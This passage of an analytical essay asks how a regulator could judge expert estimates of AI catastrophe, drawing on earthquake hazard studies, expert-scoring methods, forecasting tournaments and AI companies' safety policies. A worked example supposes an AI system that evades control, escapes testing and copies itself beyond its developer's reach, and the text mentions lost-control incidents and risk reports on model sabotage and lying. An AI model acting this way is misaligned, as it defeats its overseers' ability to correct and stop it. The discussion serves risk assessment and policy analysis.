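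The National Research Council liked the process overall. It thought that choosing experts carefully and leading their discussions skilfully could improve a study. But it found some of the statistical methods more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. It also noted that the committee claimed to have learned from many earlier studies but cited only Livermore's and EPRI's.

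### The dispute over the Swiss plants

Switzerland was the first country outside the United States to use the process. In 1999 its nuclear regulator told the operators of its four nuclear plants to update their earthquake assessments. The operators paid for a Level 4 study called PEGASOS, which finished in 2004. Four teams of three experts assessed where earthquakes might occur, five experts assessed how rock would shake, and four more assessed the soil at the plants.

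In 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, attacked both the study's method and its results in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, and presented several calculations of his own as checks. Ten scientists, including some who had led parts of PEGASOS, defended the study in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They argued that Klügel's calculations validated nothing, because they were hazard estimates based on other assumptions, some of them questionable, and a different answer did not show which one was wrong. They also complained that he had published before readers could see the study itself. Klügel's *Reply to the comment* appeared in the same journal that year.

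Klügel's employer had an interest in low hazard figures, because high ones can lead to expensive strengthening work. That doesn't make his criticism wrong. The regulator itself had concluded in a 2004 review that the study's overall range of uncertainty might be somewhat too wide, the opposite of the problem the NRC warns about. The two sides could not settle their disagreement by observation, because it concerned earthquakes too rare to count.

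The operators then paid for a follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, and this time their association, swissnuclear, also managed it. The project's average hazard figures were generally lower. The Swiss regulator, by then called ENSI, had followed the project as its official reviewer. It praised the new work on rock and soil but found the part on earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable", and so rejected the hazard results (ENSI, 2015).

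ENSI had become suspicious because much of the reduction seemed to come from the project's small changes to the earthquake sources. The project had put most of its effort into rock and soil and expected those changes to make little difference. It had stopped consulting the source experts in 2011, two years before the effect became obvious, and never went back to them. It had also decided not to carry out some of the analyses those experts had requested.

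This case bears on the objection that the sponsor pays for the study. Hanks and colleagues describe a sponsor that funds the study, hires the team and owns the results. The NRC's version lets experts with conflicts of interest take part if they disclose them. The Swiss operators do not seem to have told anyone what to conclude, and Klügel himself wrote in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016) that the scientists had worked completely independently of the sponsors. But the project's managers decided which questions got more time, and that was enough to leave a large reduction in the estimated hazard poorly examined. ENSI found weak work that happened to favour the sponsor, not a plot to lower the figures, and it could act on this because it had the power to reject the study.

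ENSI also noticed that the rock and soil experts, although they had the title of evaluator, mostly kept arguing for their own views and seemed hesitant when asked to represent the wider community.

### What a defensible estimate of AI catastrophe would contain

Budnitz and colleagues believed their principles would work equally well for subjects such as climate change. The NRC is more cautious. It considers the process suitable in principle for other natural hazards, such as tsunamis and volcanoes, but says specialists have too little experience with them to write detailed guidelines. There is even less experience with AI.

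The basic requirements still apply. An assessor would have to describe how the release could lead to a catastrophe, state the assumptions behind each step, and answer criticisms from people who had studied the argument. Suppose E and D both do this for a case in which the system escapes its developer's control. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step within the first year | E | D |
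|---|---|---|
| The system tends to evade control, and tests miss this | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| It gets copies of itself running outside the developer's control | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| People fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three steps | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

E's and D's totals differ by a factor of 200, but the two assessors agree about the system and disagree only about whether people could stop it. The evaluators can now skip the first two steps and ask both assessors what they know about shutting down computers, detecting intrusions and responding to emergencies. Budnitz and colleagues recommend isolating disagreements like this, and observe that doing so sometimes brings experts closer to agreement on the science.

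Evidence may also be relevant to one step but not another. The recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models are relevant to the second step but provide little evidence about the third, because none ended in a catastrophe of this size and the systems involved may have been much easier to stop than later ones.

The test is harder for low estimates in one respect. E can defend 1 in 100 with one sufficiently probable route to catastrophe, but to defend 1 in 20,000, D has to show that all routes together are no more probable than that, including misuse by people and routes nobody has thought of. High estimates, however, may reflect a good story, which the NRC lists among the things that lead experts to overestimate an event's probability. The 2023 survey's question about loss of control seems to have had that effect.

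An estimate can also fail the test even if its causal path is clear. The evaluators might agree that all three of E's steps are possible and still see no reason to prefer 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 for the last one. If E can't give a reason, they have a credible scenario but no defensible estimate.

### The argument that no estimate qualifies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think every estimate of extinction from AI is in this position. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

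Extinction from AI has no similar past cases for the forecaster to use. People have suggested the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably imply a very low risk, but only from existing technology.

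The forecaster could instead use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any they have seen hit Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating how much dust a large one would raise. AI risk depends on technical progress and what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that a good record of forecasting ordinary events would not show who is right about such a rare event.

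The basis for an estimate matters more when the estimate has consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that "an expert feels that it is 10%" is not a reason a sceptic has to accept. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as research, or to companies using the results privately.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities even to unique events. They object that the particular probabilities given for AI catastrophe have too little support to justify a law. Some critics missed this distinction. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a person can give a probability to any event.

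Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a stronger reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that refusing to state probabilities only hides them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they must have some idea of how large the risk is. She also points out that governments have to plan for nuclear escalation, which has hardly any precedents.

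Hickman's main evidence is a forecast about Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and to 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast shows that a group can produce useful probabilities without a large set of past cases, but it doesn't show much about AI catastrophe, because the forecasters could watch troops gathering and the question had an answer within weeks.

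She gives another example, which supports her argument better than she intended. Someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the person would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had only called extinction "very unlikely" and an attack "worrying". But consistent numbers can still have no evidence behind them, so a consistency check can justify rejecting some estimates but not admitting the rest.

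Others argue that a regulator doesn't need a precise figure. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, precautions are justified even if there is only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology humanity might not survive. A regulator with a numerical limit also doesn't need a precise figure if the estimates all fall on the same side of that limit, but the invented panel's estimates fall on both sides.

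Earthquake specialists also began with sparse data and disagreed with one another, and regulators responded by organising expert judgement rather than giving up on it. But earthquake specialists, much like asteroid researchers, had records of many small events and some physical theory connecting these to large ones, which AI assessors lack. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI estimates could become reliable, but they don't expect this soon.

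If a regulator accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and admitted no estimates, it would have no highest estimate to compare with the limit. The verdict would again depend on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, which is also why they examine the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. With the burden there, the release would go ahead. If the developer instead had to show that the system was safe enough, it would fail, because the regulator would have rejected A's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 along with E's 1 in 100.

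## Forecasting record as the test for admission

A regulator could judge assessors by their results instead of the reasons they give. It would ask them questions whose answers it already knows, or will soon learn, and admit only those who do well. The best-developed method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), more than a hundred expert panels have used it on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking.

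### How the classical model scores experts

The analyst first writes seed questions from the experts' own field, to which the experts don't know the answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

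The calibration score compares those percentages with what happened. If there are *N* seed questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *k*, and *p*ₖ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)].

The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Colson and Cooke illustrate the idea with a simpler count. A perfectly calibrated expert who answers ten questions should expect one true answer to fall outside the range between the low and high values. The chance that three or more fall outside is 7%, and the chance that five or more do is 0.2%.

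An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value any expert gave, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. If interval *k* covers a share *r*ₖ of that span, the information score is the sum of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ) over the four intervals, averaged over the questions.

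The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get zero weight. The analyst weights the others in proportion to the product of their scores and combines their answers in a linear pool. As Heuff explains in *When are there too many experts?*, the analyst chooses the cutoff by trying a series of values, scoring each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value whose combination scores best.

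### Scoring out assessor E

Suppose C, D and E from the original panel answer 20 seed questions about AI. A well-calibrated assessor would expect the four intervals to contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The information scores are invented.

| Assessor | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| D | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
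| E | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0.011 |

E is overconfident, because eight true answers fell outside E's ranges when only two should have. Without a cutoff, E would get a weight of just under 1%, and the pooled risk of catastrophe would be about 1 in 8,200, which is over the limit. With any cutoff between 0.006 and 0.62, E would get no weight, C and D would get about half each, and the pooled risk would be about 1 in 28,000, so the regulator would accept the release.

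In real panels, more members than this often get zero weight. In a study of invasive species in the American Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions about quantities that federal agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial fish catch. Seven got zero weight. The other two specialists' combined answers had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for all nine weighted equally, although both combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage.

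Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. In 15 of those studies, one expert received all the weight under the version of the model that keeps each expert's weight the same for every question. A regulator who used that 0.05 cutoff to decide whose estimates enter a credal set could be left with one expert's estimate, which would hide any disagreement about the risk.

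### The power to write the questions

The analyst fixes the formulas before anyone answers, and E's estimate of catastrophe has no effect on E's score, so E could not complain that the regulator had excluded the estimate because it was inconvenient. In the earthquake study, by contrast, officials who argued about whether to drop expert 5 could see how each choice would change the hazard.

However, the numerical cutoff depends on the answers, and everything else depends on the choice of seed questions. Suppose the analyst had left out two of the 20 questions, both with true answers outside E's range but near the middle of C's and D's. E's calibration score would rise from 0.006 to 0.064. If the regulator used a fixed cutoff of 0.05, E would return with a weight of about 9%, and the pooled risk would be about 1 in 1,000. This sensitivity is not unusual. *Cross validation for the classical model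 of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

Whoever writes the questions can exploit this without seeing anyone's answers. If they know that E expects rapid progress in AI, they can ask mainly about areas where progress has been slow.

A set of questions can also be unfair by accident. The chi-square calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent, but they often share a cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that one shared surprise can push many true answers outside an expert's ranges, and the formula then counts a single mistake many times. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. For three studies on political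 violence, terrorism and oil markets, he estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Forecasting questions about AI are especially likely to be correlated. Twenty questions about test scores in different subjects may all depend on how fast AI is improving in general, so an expert who misjudged that speed could get nearly all of them wrong. The usual software has a setting that reduces the effective number of questions, but until Calleo derived a value for it, analysts had no statistical basis for choosing one. His corrected scores are fairer to individual experts, but they did not improve the combined forecasts in his simulations.

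### Whether scoring experts improves the answer

In an early comparison of 45 studies, the classical model beat equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) faults the comparison for measuring success with the model's own formula and on the same seed questions that had determined the weights.

A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the questions and check the forecasts on the rest. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, removing one question at a time, and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers applied the same method to more studies, and only one found a significant advantage.

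Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because the expert who did best on the removed question loses credit for it just before the weights are tested on that question. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and a second gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance.

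Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on every possible selection of 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and a result at least this good would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the score multiplies calibration by information, and performance weights scored higher because their forecasts were more precise. They produced about twice as much information as equal weights, while their calibration was about a quarter worse. A regulator worried about rare disasters might prefer the wider, better-calibrated forecasts that equal weights produce.

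These tests also used few questions, only ten in most of the 33 studies. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argued that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Calleo adds that if the questions share a cause, splitting them randomly into two halves puts the same surprise in both, which rewards experts who happened to be right about it.

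Researchers later observed the quantities that the panels were set up to forecast in only two of the 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones, so most of those forecasts remain unchecked. The evidence shows that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others of the same kind.

### The 2022 tournament after three years

The best evidence on whether forecasting records can be used to choose among estimates of AI catastrophe comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants made short-term forecasts and estimated long-run risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in September 2025.

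Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

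Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
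| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A regulator who used all 38 questions would treat domain experts and superforecasters as equals, but one who used only these four would favour the domain experts. AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', so the choice of questions could raise the panel's estimates even if nobody had looked at those estimates when choosing.

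Four questions with a common cause are weak evidence of better judgement, though. Domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and there both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect new technology to advance quickly.

The institute also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, though with only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates to believe. The next large group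 of questions will have answers in 2030.

### Later results on AI progress

Other comparisons also found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In Jacob Steinhardt's experiment from 2021 to 2023, they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters had not, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and likewise found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

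In a survey of predictions for 2025, participants were collectively about right on AI benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

If a regulator scored people on how well they predicted the speed of AI progress, company leaders might qualify more easily than superforecasters. The leaders would have qualified by predicting what their systems can do, which is different from predicting how much harm those systems will cause.

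AI systems might qualify too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a summer 2026 contest by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. Alexander thinks researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones about what would follow if something else happened. A regulator deciding on a release is asking a conditional question. AI forecasters would also make it easier to stack a panel, because an interested party could run dozens that pass the test and submit the one whose estimate suits it best.

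### Whether skill carries over to an unseen catastrophe

The argument for selecting assessors by record is that some people forecast better than others, so a regulator should give more weight to the better forecasters' estimates of catastrophe. This works only if skill at predicting events over the next few years also helps in estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

Some evidence supports this premise. A forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast substantially better than others. Habits that probably help with ordinary questions, such as considering base rates and admitting uncertainty, should also help with unusual ones. The gap between the 2022 participants and the public suggests that some people can forecast poorly across several subjects.

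But forecasting skill doesn't always transfer, even between questions with known answers. Cooke and his colleagues found that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these questions don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Colson and Cooke therefore want seed questions to be closely related to the question the experts will be asked. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as AI catastrophe does.

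Ordinary forecasting also gives people feedback that they cannot get from estimating catastrophe. Suppose D puts the chance of catastrophe from this release at 1 in 20,000 and E puts it at 1 in 100. If nothing goes wrong, E's squared error is 0.0001 and D's is almost zero. It would take about 300 similar releases without a catastrophe before the evidence favoured D by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour E by 200 to 1, but the regulator would learn this too late to prevent it.

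The lack of correlation in the 2022 tournament also makes it hard to dismiss high estimates as the work of poor forecasters, or low ones as coming from people who don't understand AI. A regulator could reasonably use forecasting record as a minimum standard, to exclude people whose forecasts are careless across many subjects. If D and E both meet that standard, using their records to choose between them would require evidence that nobody has yet produced.

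### Nearer questions that divide the assessors

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to identify the members of LEAP, its continuing panel, who were most accurate about AI and see what they believe about other topics. Such tournaments would produce much more data about AI, but a question helps to choose between D and E only if they answer it differently.

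In the example of a system escaping its developer's control, D and E agreed about the escape but disagreed about whether people could stop the system in time. The regulator could ask D and E how often people will need more than a week to stop an escaped system. Suppose E says half the time and D says 5%. If ten systems then escape and people stop each one within a week, that outcome is about 600 times as likely under D's answer as under E's, assuming the cases are independent.

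This tests E's model of the danger as well as E's general skill, so it depends less on the doubtful premise about transfer. It still requires the two assessors to agree beforehand that a week's delay is evidence about the chance of catastrophe. E might reply that the first ten systems were weaker than the one awaiting approval.

Cyber risk offers more questions of this kind than most AI dangers because attacks are common. Anterola and colleagues' 90% interval for the yearly damage from cybercrime is already in the form the classical model uses. An analyst could ask experts for similar ranges on the number of attacks next year or the share that succeed, then use the results to weight their later estimates of the same quantities. The weights would be much less reliable for an attack a thousand times larger than any on record.

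A regulator cannot score forecasts of a biological catastrophe because the event is too rare, but it can score forecasts of some earlier steps. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and skilled forecasters to predict how language models will affect biological risk. A regulator could ask a similar panel how much a model will help novices complete a harmless laboratory task, then run the experiment and score the answers within months. The regulator would learn who understands that step, but not who is right about whether someone would try to cause an epidemic or whether health authorities would contain it.

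## Conflicts of interest when AI developers choose the estimates

For now, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly assess the risks themselves. Their staff choose the tests, judge the results and advise on whether to release a model, and the company earns money if it releases the model. A regulator that relied on a developer's estimates would have to decide how far to trust them, and whether to trust the developer's critics any more.

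### What a conflict of interest is

A person has a conflict of interest when something they could gain or lose might distort their professional judgement. This definition is based on the US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). An assessor who receives shares in an AI developer has a conflict from that day on, whatever estimate they later give. Owning the shares doesn't mean the estimate is biased, and an assessor without shares can also be biased.

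Money is the most obvious interest, whether from salary, shares, contracts or donations. Assessors may also have careers to protect, because they want a promotion or have predicted disaster in public and don't want to look foolish. Ideological interests are commitments to a worldview, such as the belief that AI will cure most diseases or that it will probably kill everyone.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object to putting beliefs in the same category as financial interests. Everyone has beliefs, so a rule against them could disqualify anyone. A regulator can deal with an assessor's financial interest by asking them to sell shares or leave the panel. It can't ask them to give up a conviction, so it has to appoint people with different convictions and check everyone's reasons.

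### What sponsorship does to conclusions

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the second ratio, if 60% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of the sponsored ones would.

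Part of this difference might not be bias, because companies may sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. The evidence on harmful side effects, the closest counterpart to a catastrophe, was inconclusive. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harm, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies had better blinding, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

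An experiment on court experts avoids the problem of companies backing likely winners. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders with two standard risk instruments. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put a typical prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Differences were larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgement.

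Neither study provides a correction factor for estimates of AI catastrophe, but those estimates depend on judgement far more than a drug trial does. On the invented panel, D's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is half the limit of 1 in 10,000. If D worked for the developer, this could bias the estimate without D noticing, even if D were entirely honest. If it had lowered the estimate by a factor of three, D's unbiased figure would be about 1 in 6,700, which is over the limit.

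### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's procedure in more detail than most. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The procedure centres on a Risk Report published every three to six months.

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
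3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors.
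5. Anthropic publishes the report with some passages removed.

The reports don't follow the schedule of model releases. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it, but they must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' systems create much of the danger anyway. This exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument especially tempting.

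The same executives propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The July version changed the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic now specifies that the threshold is not crossed if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools. It reasons that a steady pace doesn't indicate runaway self-improvement, which the threshold is meant to detect.

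That is a reasonable argument, but the company was redefining a limit on its own conduct a week before it took stock of its models for the August report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It also thinks the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

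Anthropic's employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and the company promises in the policy to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, but only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to be satisfied with it. An employee who shared E's view could comment that the risk was 1 in 100, and the comment would reach the board, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to include it in the published report.

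### What outsiders see

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report when it came out.

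Outside reviews have taken place anyway, on varying terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work for METR. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They saw only the company's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but little of the evidence behind it.

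METR had access to far more information for a later assessment, but it could publish less. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a real safety concern, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust those conclusions without seeing most of the evidence for them.

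### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's staff report on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI said when it updated the procedure that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews both reports and judges the remaining risk. The group recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

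The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other teams, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for an assessment, though the other teams may do the work just as well.

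Less is publicly known about how Google DeepMind decides. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside the company, if any, can halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. The institute recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

Developers also decide when their models need a new assessment, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. Google had promised one whenever an update added significant new capabilities or materially improved performance. It then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied.

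Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, it published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. This seems plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

### Capability levels and words in place of probabilities

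The three companies' main frameworks define levels of capability, but none states the highest probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets the definitions side by side. OpenAI rates a capability as "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a serious risk of a new kind of route. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" are points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

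Someone then has to judge whether the safeguards for each level are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, though it does not commit to following all of its industry recommendations regardless of what competitors do. A regulator with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell from either phrase whether a model met it.

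The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires measurable tiers of risk, but a company may define them by capability alone, and estimates of risk are optional. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet such legal requirements. The new document has sections on risk tiers and on deciding which risks to accept, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

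Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even if xAI had enforced the limit, it applied to how often a model lies on a test, not to the probability of catastrophe.

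Anthropic rates the risk itself as well as capability levels, though in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated the risk for a later model, Mythos Preview, as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

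Readers can tell from these words that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, but not whether it is within any particular limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability of up to 10%. All five members of the invented panel could call a catastrophe "very unlikely" in that sense, although their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Anthropic may mean a much narrower range. A company could reasonably reply that an exact figure would suggest knowledge it doesn't have, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such probabilities.

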